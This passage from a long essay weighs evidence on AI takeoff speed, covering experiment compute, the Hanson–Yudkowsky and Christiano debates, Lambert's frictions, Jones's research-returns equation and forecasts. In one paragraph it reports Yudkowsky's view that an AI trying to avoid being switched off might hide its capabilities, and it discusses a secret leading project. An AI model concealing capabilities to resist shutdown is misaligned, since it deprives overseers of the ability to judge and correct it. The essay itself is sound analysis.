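*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a cleaner breakdown for an open project, counting the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of fairly small language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Excluding data generation, development (trial runs, failed runs and comparisons) took 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82.2 per cent. The share was about half for the institute's earlier models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages. A model that needs only pretraining has one main cycle of development,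 while Olmo 3 had at least six, each with its own settings to test. Development took 68.5 per cent of the compute for pretraining and over 90 per cent for every stage after the main training.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports the size of the runs in the project that produced the speech model Moshi. Runs of less than one GPU-day made up 42 per cent of all runs but used almost no compute. The most demanding 13 per cent used 89 per cent of the compute. Final runs took no more than 15.5 per cent in any part of the project, so most of the compute in the demanding runs went to development. Moshi's developers evidently could not learn everything they needed from very small runs.

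These shares show that developers find experiments worth paying for, but not that progress would stall without them. A company with plenty of chips and few good researchers will sensibly run many experiments, because they are cheaper than the researchers' time. If research labour became almost free, the same company might think much longer before each experiment. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute goes to running AI systems as researchers, so nobody outside the companies knows how this balance is shifting. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that even when research is largely automated, the leading company will give 35 per cent of its compute to experiments and only 5 to 10 per cent to running the AI researchers.

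Exploration takes a lot of compute, and this may also help rivals. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn which ideas succeeded from published work, rumours or the leader's models, and skip many of the failed trials. It should then be able to put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, so the evidence is thin.

### Is compute really growing slowly?

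By ordinary standards, compute is growing very fast. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

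Growth at this rate is slow only compared with the progress a software intelligence explosion would bring. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, software quality doubles nine times in about 17 months, a factor of 512. If the stock of chips kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, it would grow about fivefold in that time. For software to improve as projected, experiments would then have to become about a hundred times more informative per unit of compute, or each doubling would have to require far fewer of them. The sceptical case can hold even while the supply of chips keeps growing, as long as progress depends so heavily on experiments that a fivefold increase is far too small.

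### Ways to reduce the cost

Small trials are the most obvious way to save compute, and they often work. NASNet's search used images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the building block it found then outperformed the best human designs on ImageNet, a much harder collection of larger photographs. But small trials can mislead, because some methods help only at large scale and others stop helping there.

Developers can limit that risk by increasing the scale in steps, a method known as successive halving. They might start with 1,024 candidates at 1/1,024 of full scale, drop the worse half, test the rest at twice the scale, and continue until one candidate has had a full run. Each of the 11 rounds uses as much compute as one full run, so the search uses as much as 11 full runs, compared with 1,024 if every candidate were tested at full scale. But if a method performs poorly at small scale and would excel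 at large scale, developers drop it in the first round without learning how well it would have done.

Better judgement multiplies these savings. If AI researchers can rule out nine in ten candidates by reasoning alone, they can start with about 100 instead of 1,000 and give each one a larger first trial. Proponents of a fast takeoff expect these gains to be large, since millions of AI researchers could study every past experiment in detail before running a new one. ENAS and DiscoRL are reasons to take this seriously, because in both cases a clever search method saved far more compute than extra chips could have supplied.

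A developer can also recover the compute used in a search through savings on later runs. If a search uses as much compute as ten full runs and finds a method that halves the compute for every later run, the developer recovers that compute after 20 more runs. That might be an excellent use of compute in normal times, but in a takeoff that lasts 17 months, a developer whose full runs take 100 days has time for only about five of them in a row. Unless those runs become much shorter, or the developer makes many smaller runs that also benefit, the savings come too late to make up for the search. A faster takeoff leaves even less time to recover the compute. Discoveries that also reduce the compute needed to run the finished model help more, because those savings begin on the first day of use and free up chips for the next experiments.

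## The case for gradual progress shared by many developers

The argument from compute would lose most of its force if someone found a way to test new training methods with little compute. The economist Robin Hanson's objection would still apply, because it concerns how many people it takes to produce a useful technology. He expects machines eventually to do nearly all mental work better than people, and he accepts that the change could be quick. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from their 2008 exchange. There Hanson wrote that history gives reason to watch, some time in the next century, for a transition of several years to economic growth a hundred to a thousand times faster. The world economy would then double every few days or weeks. But he doubts that one project could make that jump while everyone else stayed behind.

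### Thousands of small insights

Hanson's test case was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help people make better tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson argued that if a head start in self-improving tools could put a small team far ahead of its rivals, it should have done so for Engelbart's. Instead Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a demonstration of modern software would have made much difference, since good tools depend on thousands of small insights that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

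Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. A mouse saves an inventor some time but doesn't improve the inventor's brain, which does the hard part. An AI system that improved its own thinking would improve the hard part. That is a good reason not to treat Engelbart's failure as a forecast for AI, but it doesn't show that a stronger loop would stay inside one team.

In 2014 Hanson made this point on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He asked how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could innovate faster than everyone else put together. He thinks of intelligence as skill at many different mental tasks, which takes thousands of good software modules, each suited to its own job. A team that improves a module usually sells access to it, which funds the team's next project and lets other teams build on the improvement. A project that keeps its improvements secret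 gives up that income, and it gains little advantage if better software speeds up research outside the project nearly as much as inside.

Hanson compared the idea of a lone superintelligence to a mistake someone in the year 1000 might have made about industry. Told only that industry was coming and involved iron and coal, this person might have pictured a single blacksmith building an industry and using it to command a city. Industry actually developed through thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

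The comparison assumes that a complicated product needs many inventors. Open Philanthropy (2016) questioned this after talking with Hanson. A few insights might not directly make an AI system good at many things, but they might let it learn very quickly to get better at them. A small set of learning algorithms would then have produced a complicated system. Neural networks have roughly this form, with a short training program and an enormous number of parameters. So the complexity of a finished mind is poor evidence about how many people must contribute to it. The engineering needed to run that short program on tens of thousands of chips is better evidence for Hanson's view.

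### Could a leader keep its insights secret?

During the debate, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger when a few crucial choices decide the quality of the product, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be smaller when information leaks and competitors share standards that help them use what leaks. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work, which he expected to matter most for AI.

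He also thought AI systems would find it very hard to trade what they had learned. Two systems that formed their concepts separately would, in effect, think in different languages, so training a new system from scratch would usually be easier for a developer than importing another system's knowledge. Hanson answered that academic researchers neglect compatibility because they are paid to write papers, and that commercial developers would work much harder at it.

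Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how long a leader could stay hidden. Yudkowsky often spoke of weeks, but he said his argument would still hold for a takeoff of two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". The Manhattan Project, an obvious precedent, hid the atomic bomb from the public for about three years, but during that time spies inside it passed the design to the Soviet Union.

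### Merely good comes before excellent

Christiano observes that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they can build the thing itself. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI system would still be extremely valuable, so some developer would build and sell it first, and the sales would attract money for the next version. By the time any system was excellent at improving AI, systems that were only good at it would already have been speeding up research for everyone who could buy access. To get ahead, the excellent system would have to improve faster than competitors who were already progressing quickly.

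Christiano defines a "slow" takeoff by a four-year doubling of world output, and he also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If output doubled over eight, four, two and then one years, it would grow sixteenfold in 15 years. At today's rate it would grow by a little over half. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* calls "slow" a misnomer for this reason. In Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. That path is gradual at every point, but it would leave a legislature time for perhaps one serious attempt at a law. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

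Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops have thresholds, returning to his nuclear comparison. Over ten thousand rounds, the gains add up to about 1,000 times the first gain if k, the return on each improvement, is 0.999, but about 22 million times if k is 1.001. A mediocre self-improver and an excellent one might differ in k by no more than 0.002.

The arithmetic is right, but the two cases take many rounds to diverge. After a hundred rounds, the totals are about 95 and 105. A hundred rounds take neutrons in a bomb about a millionth of a second, but a hundred rounds of AI research would take more than eight years if each took a month. So crossing the threshold would be abrupt only if the rounds were very short, or if k kept rising well past 1.

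Yudkowsky also asked how long mediocre self-improvement would precede the excellent kind. People took about ten thousand years to go from mediocre improvement of their own mental tools to building crude AI, which is a very short time by the standards of evolution. By analogy, he suggested, the gap in AI might be only a month. Events have favoured Christiano on this point. Astral Codex Ten counted OpenAI's Codex, a coding model from 2021, as an early contributor to AI research, and by that count the mediocre stage has already lasted about five years.

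His best reply is that AI can improve smoothly on a measured scale and still change society suddenly. Suppose an AI system's ability triples every year on a scale where an average person scores 100. The rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of progress is the same. Developers can often predict a language model's prediction error years ahead, but nobody knew beforehand what level of error would make the model useful for programming. Christiano answered that he would also predict gradual change in the things people care about, such as the money AI earns and the jobs it does.

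Yudkowsky doubted that those figures would give much warning. Regulators could keep useful systems off the market for years, and a system trying to avoid being switched off might hide its capabilities. Either could keep economic growth looking ordinary until shortly before a catastrophe. This makes his position hard to refute with economic data, but regulation does cause delays, which matter for any test based on world output.

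### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Hanson and Christiano made these arguments before language models could do useful AI research. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains such models, wrote *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) after the models had begun doing such research. He agrees that they are becoming central to building their successors, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

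Lambert argues that self-improvement can run away only if models keep producing better models in a closed loop, each model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process does not lose efficiency as it runs. He describes three kinds of friction that interfere with this.

**Automated research is too narrow.** AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, for example, lets agents run experiments to reduce that error. But a lower error doesn't guarantee a more useful model, and a more useful model is not necessarily better at designing its successor. The best researchers make many ideas work together while tracking many measures. Lambert says that over 90 per cent of the challenge in post-training, the work done on a model after its main training, lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. AutoML,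 which automated the choice of architectures and settings, caused great excitement during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job. This friction weakens the amplification, because gains on narrow tasks may add little to a model's ability to do the next round of research.

**Extra agents add less and less.** Ten thousand copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and somebody has to direct them. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, that only some people can get more value out of 30 or 40, and that few could think of 300 tasks a day. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

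speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can be divided among n workers. If p is 90 per cent, ten agents make the work about 5 times as fast, and ten thousand agents make it just under 10 times as fast. The remaining tenth limits the speedup. Lambert includes in it the judgement of the best researchers and the time that experiments take.

**People control the resources.** Companies have to divide their chips between research and earning money, and their leaders decide which projects to back. Lambert thinks this slows progress only a little. It matters more for whether AI development comes to run without people, since he thinks a company is unlikely to let AI systems run the whole process of developing a model unsupervised, with billions of dollars of compute.

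Amdahl's law also supports the case for fast takeoff. If p rises from 90 to 99 per cent, ten thousand agents make the work 99 times as fast instead of 10, and at 99.9 per cent about 900 times. Raising p from zero to 9 per cent speeds the work up by only a tenth. Steady progress in automating research could therefore have little visible effect for years and then a very large one, as Yudkowsky described to Christiano. A reader of Interconnects asked whether the friction was fixed or only today's bottleneck, and much of Lambert's case depends on the answer. His doubts about narrow research suggest that he expects the last few per cent to remain hard to automate for a long time.

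Friction alone would not make progress linear. If each improvement would lead to 1.5 further ones and friction wastes 30 per cent of them, k is still 1.05 and growth continues to accelerate. If friction wastes 40 per cent, k is 0.9 and progress fades. Progress is linear only if k stays close to 1, so losses have to grow about as fast as the models' research ability. Lambert believes that losses do grow, and cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence, that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, is weak because technology has advanced enormously since then.

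Lambert's more persuasive doubt is about new paradigms. He expects AI to automate engineering and then basic model research, but he sees no simple route from there to discoveries on the scale of reasoning models. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that returns will diminish within the current paradigm, but allows that capable systems might find a new one, at first by working with human researchers.

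### Which expectations have held up by 2026?

Both sides of the 2008 debate made mistakes about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky expected deep insights to matter most, and thought a well-designed mind would need little data and little computation. He ridiculed the plan of buying a computer as fast as a brain and running the best available neural network on it, but developers have since done something quite close to that with great success. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Language models have made Cyc's method look like a dead end, but they depend on a vast store of human writing, which is consistent with Hanson's view that AI would have to inherit human knowledge on a large scale.

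The retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* put Hanson slightly ahead overall, partly on the grounds that neural networks had turned out to share knowledge quite easily. Commenters disputed this. Developers can average the parameters of two models that began from the same training, but they mostly train new models without reusing old ones, as Yudkowsky expected. Knowledge does also spread when developers train one model on text written by another. This supports Hanson's view that an advance is hard to keep to oneself, although systems rarely trade parts as he imagined.

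*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* expresses puzzlement at Yudkowsky's apparent belief that a small organisation could beat Google or a government to human-level AI. The evidence so far is against that belief, since the leaders are companies that spend billions of dollars on compute. But Hanson's open market of many contributors has not appeared at the frontier either. Lambert sees two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly there. Hanson's timing looks even worse. He told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that AI was probably at least a century away and that the current boom did not seem different from earlier ones. Someone can reject that forecast and still accept his argument about shared innovation.

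Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on any test, because both expected steady progress up to the point where, in Yudkowsky's view, everyone suddenly dies. Years of steady progress are therefore weak evidence for either view. Christiano did predict that AI would attract enormous investment before it became superintelligent, and it has. He argued that sudden advances such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, happened because too few people had been working on the problem. He expected fewer surprises with far more money in AI.

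Christiano and Yudkowsky made one formal bet, on whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the result is mild evidence against Christiano. He put the chance below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Because Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely, someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasters should now favour him by about two to one. However, the bet was about the speed of progress, and two companies reached the standard within days of each other, as Christiano's picture of many competing developers would suggest.

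The main claims are untested because no AI system has gone through a takeoff. Christiano's economic criterion for a slow takeoff may also go unmet for a reason that has little to do with jumps in ability. Suppose world output first doubles within a single year in 2031. For that takeoff to count as slow, output would also have to double between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030, so growth would have to become about six times as fast almost at once. If companies and regulators take several years to put new systems to use, Christiano's prediction could fail by his own criterion even if AI had improved smoothly and many developers had kept pace.

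## Do improvements get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply?

Paul Allen's complexity brake is a claim about how quickly research gets harder. Economists have measured this in farming, medicine and computer chips, mostly with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones wanted to explain why economic growth had stayed steady while the number of researchers rose many times over. Applied to AI, his equation gives a simple condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

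### Jones's equation

growth in A per year = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only about 41 per cent, because they have the same ideas or repeat each other's tests. A developer would then need four times as many researchers to double the pace.

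The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, a fall of about 24 per cent if β is 0.4. Steady progress then needs a growing number of researchers, as economists find in most industries.

AI researchers change this because L can grow with A. When each copy of an AI researcher needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If K is a fixed stock of chips, L equals K × A, and the equation becomes:

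growth rate of A = c × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates without more people or chips. If β is larger, progress slows. The return to research, r, is λ/β, so progress accelerates when r exceeds 1.

Each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β−λ). If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. If β is 0.6 instead, r is about 0.83 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent more time. The table shows the time needed for ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, in both cases.

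| Time for the first doubling | Ten doublings if r = 1.25 | Ten doublings if r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 45 months | 84 months |
| 1 month | 7.5 months | 14 months |

In this example, the starting pace matters more than whether r is above or below 1. Progress that is slowing down can still be very fast for a year or two if millions of AI researchers begin work at once, and accelerating progress can take years to become dramatic.

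Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the condition with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the next two take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued, all later doublings would in theory happen within eight months of the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress accelerates only when the number of papers per doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

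Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ to 1. With an r of 1.25, each doubling would then take 13 per cent less time than the last, instead of 7 per cent less. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but λ affects how sharply.

Taken literally, any r above 1 leads to infinite efficiency at a finite date, which nobody expects. Ord shows that such growth is harder to reach than economic models suggest, because the time for each round of improvement would also have to shrink towards zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. His r is a different exponent from Eth and Davidson's, so the two sets of values are not comparable.

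### Do diminishing returns rule out an explosion?

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude would be extraordinary, and that its proponents have not offered strong enough evidence for it. He sees good evidence of diminishing returns instead. Chipmakers kept doubling the transistor density of their chips about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad expects AI research to get harder in a similar way.

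However, the figures for chips, Thorstad's clearest example of ideas getting harder to find, imply a return far above 1. Over about 43 years, density doubled around 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was roughly 5. If the number of chip designers had risen in proportion to density, as the number of AI researchers might rise with efficiency, chip design would have accelerated sharply. Davidson earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Eth and Davidson think these figures may be somewhat too high, because factory workers' growing experience and larger production runs also lowered costs, but returns were still high enough for acceleration.

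Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. For example, the Elo ratings of chess programs (the standard measure of playing strength) rose fairly steadily while their computing power multiplied. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Chess ratings also don't measure how much a more capable system adds to AI research, which is what matters in this dispute.

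Thorstad has a stronger case about how long acceleration could last. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware, but they see no reason why those limits should be just above the level of the first systems able to automate AI research. Ten quick doublings might be too few to count as the sustained growth that Thorstad doubts, but they would be enough for a fast takeoff.

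### What is the return in AI research?

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by comparing gains in efficiency with growth in research effort. For computer vision, they measured effort by counting the authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Eth and Davidson report these central estimates:

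| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Computer vision is the most relevant field in the table, because the chess programs and the two kinds of mathematical solver mostly don't use deep learning, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns data instead of compute. But the 90 per cent range for computer vision, 0.8 to 2.4, includes values above and below the threshold. Counting authors is also a rough way to measure effort, because the average author may have become more or less productive as the field grew.

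Eth and Davidson adjust these estimates for AI as a whole. They think improvements after the main training run might double r, and that new capabilities might double it again, since a measure of efficiency misses much of their value. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then halve this to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year. Each adjustment is a judgement about a factor of around two, which is enough to move the computer vision estimate from 1.4 to 0.7. The newer estimates in the projection by Chan and colleagues, 1.2 to 1.9, probably need a similar reduction.

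A further difficulty is that researchers usually measure how efficiently a model can be trained, but the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently it can be run. Eth and Davidson note that making a model a tenth of the size without loss of ability cuts the compute needed to run it by a factor of 10 but the compute needed to train it by a factor of 100, because a smaller model also needs less data. If all efficiency gains worked this way, the number of AI researchers would grow only with the square root of A, and progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 2.

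The record is more favourable than that. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image recognition model halved about every 16 months, and the compute needed to run one halved about every 15. Greater training efficiency also lets a developer train a more capable model with the same chips, and one excellent researcher may be worth more than two good ones. These points support using r = 1 as a rough threshold, but they don't justify treating an estimate of 1.2 as clear evidence of an explosion.

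Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, if AI has fully automated AI research, the stock of chips stays fixed and nobody intervenes. They were reluctant to give a number because they worried readers would rely on it too much.

The estimates in Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) depend on how much full automation initially speeds up research, on r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

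Some of that 60 per cent doesn't require an explosion. Eth and Davidson describe a case where r is 0.9 and software first doubles in three days. Progress slows after that, but the first year still brings about five years of progress at today's rate. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they compare to the present pace.

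These judgements are about what would follow full automation, so they are little help in predicting when it might happen. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked for a forecast that did not assume full automation. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 per cent.

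### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether today's AI systems, which still work alongside people, are already close to self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is a product of three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort from more capable AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. They estimate that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, and assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. In their formula, this corresponds to a value of 6.5 for the last quantity.

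The calculation uses 1 for the return to research because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the stock of chips have each roughly tripled every year, so progress has grown about as fast as effort. Each extra ECI point must then raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

This follows the same logic as Jones's condition. At about 15 per cent per point, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, so doubling efficiency doubles effort. If the return is exactly 1, progress then continues at a steady exponential rate. If effort more than doubled, progress would accelerate.

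To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model raised productivity by about zero. For the later model, they used a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, below the threshold of 15 per cent, which would give a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

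The fourfold figure is probably much too high. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and total research effort rises less than their own productivity because it also depends on experiments. A separate METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4 per cent.

But other errors could make the loop look weaker than it is. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If productivity doubled from two to four times its original level over the last 4.5 points, the loop would already be at the threshold.

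The return to research is also uncertain. If it were 1.9, the highest central estimate that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, and a real fourfold gain would pass it. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency across all stages of development improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold further. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months. If that increase counts as research effort, effort has grown faster than assumed and the return is lower.

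Cunningham and colleagues present the calculation as very rough. It gives some reason to think AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself in 2026, because even a generous productivity figure was too low for that under their main assumptions. It doesn't rule out very fast progress, since companies also use their growing revenue to buy more chips. The researchers model this wider economic loop separately and have not yet estimated its strength.

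### Naam's five to ten times

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, estimating in a September 2026 essay for the blog Noahpinion that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress very rapidly by the standards of other technologies and to become superhuman in fields such as formal mathematics, where computers can check answers and generate unlimited practice problems. But he doubts that this will lead to general superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

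The shortfall is much smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' figures, since going from 9 to 15 per cent per point takes less than a doubling. In their model, a loop that is five to ten times too weak would mean that AI had raised research effort by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 since early 2025. That is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported, but close to the lower end of METR's survey. Much of the gap between the two estimates could therefore come from different views of how productive AI has made researchers.

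Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's record of how often its models complete real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. Their success rate fell to 80 per cent at a task length of about 15 minutes, and that length changed little over the first seven months of 2026. On METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80 per cent of the time at a length of about three hours. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the length of coding task a model can handle at this success rate doubles with every five ECI points. Naam used it to calculate lengths of about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

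The contrast is a good reason not to infer research ability from benchmark scores, though Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. OpenAI's record is also an imperfect measure of the loop's strength because it counts a task as a success only if nobody intervened. A researcher who corrects an agent twice during a day-long project may still finish it several times faster, and Jones's equation depends on that increase in output.

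The tasks may also have changed during the year. Researchers tend to assign harder and vaguer work to better tools, so the success rate could stay flat while the models improved. Comparing old and new models fairly would require giving them the same tasks.

The strength of the loop depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. The length of task that a model can handle at one moment doesn't show that rate of change. A flat trend over seven months is more relevant and counts somewhat against acceleration, but it ends in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

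Naam also cites Anthropic's chart of its own research, in which Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of tasks but completed none autonomously. The chart is strong evidence that the research was not yet fully automated, but weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation, which is the case Eth and Davidson analyse.

### Picking the low apples

A single number for efficiency can hide an important difference between people and AI agents. Jones's equation treats every hour of research labour alike, but agents may be very good at some improvements and unable to find others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents to robots that pick apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. In their model, the share of improvements still undiscovered is:

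h × e^(−ax−by) + (1−h) × e^(−ax)

Here h is the share of improvements that agents can find, x and y are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and a and b measure how quickly each finds improvements. Since y appears only in the part of the formula for improvements within the agents' reach, no amount of spending on agents will produce the others.

Suppose there are 100 undiscovered improvements and agents can reach 40 of them. In each round of spending, agents find three quarters of those still within their reach, which is 30, then 7.5, then fewer than two. For the same spending, people find a fifth of all the improvements that remain, which is 20, then 16, then about 13. The agents start well ahead, but by the end of the third round people have found about 49 improvements and the agents about 39.

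Running an agent twice therefore doesn't give twice the benefit. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could contribute between a week and a month of a skilled professional's work on a given problem. Further progress needed people or a better model. Each new model would get a little further and bring another one-time gain. With frequent releases, these gains could look like smooth acceleration.

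Results from a public contest support this. Since May 2024, competitors have cut the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. A human contributor's new optimiser, Muon, reduced the time by 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. One contribution made with AI help saved about 1.2 per cent by replacing slow code with a faster library call, and another saved about 0.9 per cent by merging two operations. In Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut training time by 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed these changes, but many were adjustments to numerical settings.

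Cunningham and colleagues describe a related limit, similar to Amdahl's law. If AI can improve only one of two processes that training requires, the compute the other needs soon limits the total saving. A company in this situation could see a burst of progress and mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

The apple-picking model allows for self-sustaining improvement, because the improvements that AI agents find can extend their reach. Cunningham and Shetty measure reach by the length of task an agent can complete. Improvement accelerates only if each doubling of that length produces more than one doubling in the next generation. That depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach, which nobody knows.

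The apple-picking model also leaves out that human discoveries often create new easy improvements for agents, which is a reason for optimism about them. For example, someone has to invent an optimiser before an agent can tune its settings. Once agents can find every improvement that people can, Jones's equation with AI labour becomes the better guide. The apple-picking model is therefore most useful for the years before full automation.

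Recent results in mathematics suggest that the range of problems agents can solve can grow quickly. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped solve about fifty of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, mostly the easiest, while about six hundred remained open. By September, Naam notes, OpenAI had reported an AI-generated proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can easily check a formal proof. But Cunningham and Shetty expect pretraining, where experiments are slow and expensive, to be among the hardest areas for agents.

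## Can more AI researchers make up for limited compute?

Jones's equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but a developer produces that effort from both labour and experiments. Once AI systems can do the research, labour could grow a thousandfold while the number of chips hardly changes. The extra researchers could choose experiments better, run them at a smaller scale and stop the hopeless ones early. The speedup would depend on how many experiments this extra labour can replace.

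Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and they often use a formula in which it stays constant:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, L is research labour, K is experimental compute and α is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ), where ρ is the Greek letter rho. As ρ approaches zero, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes L^α × K^(1−α), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so more of one adds little without more of the other.

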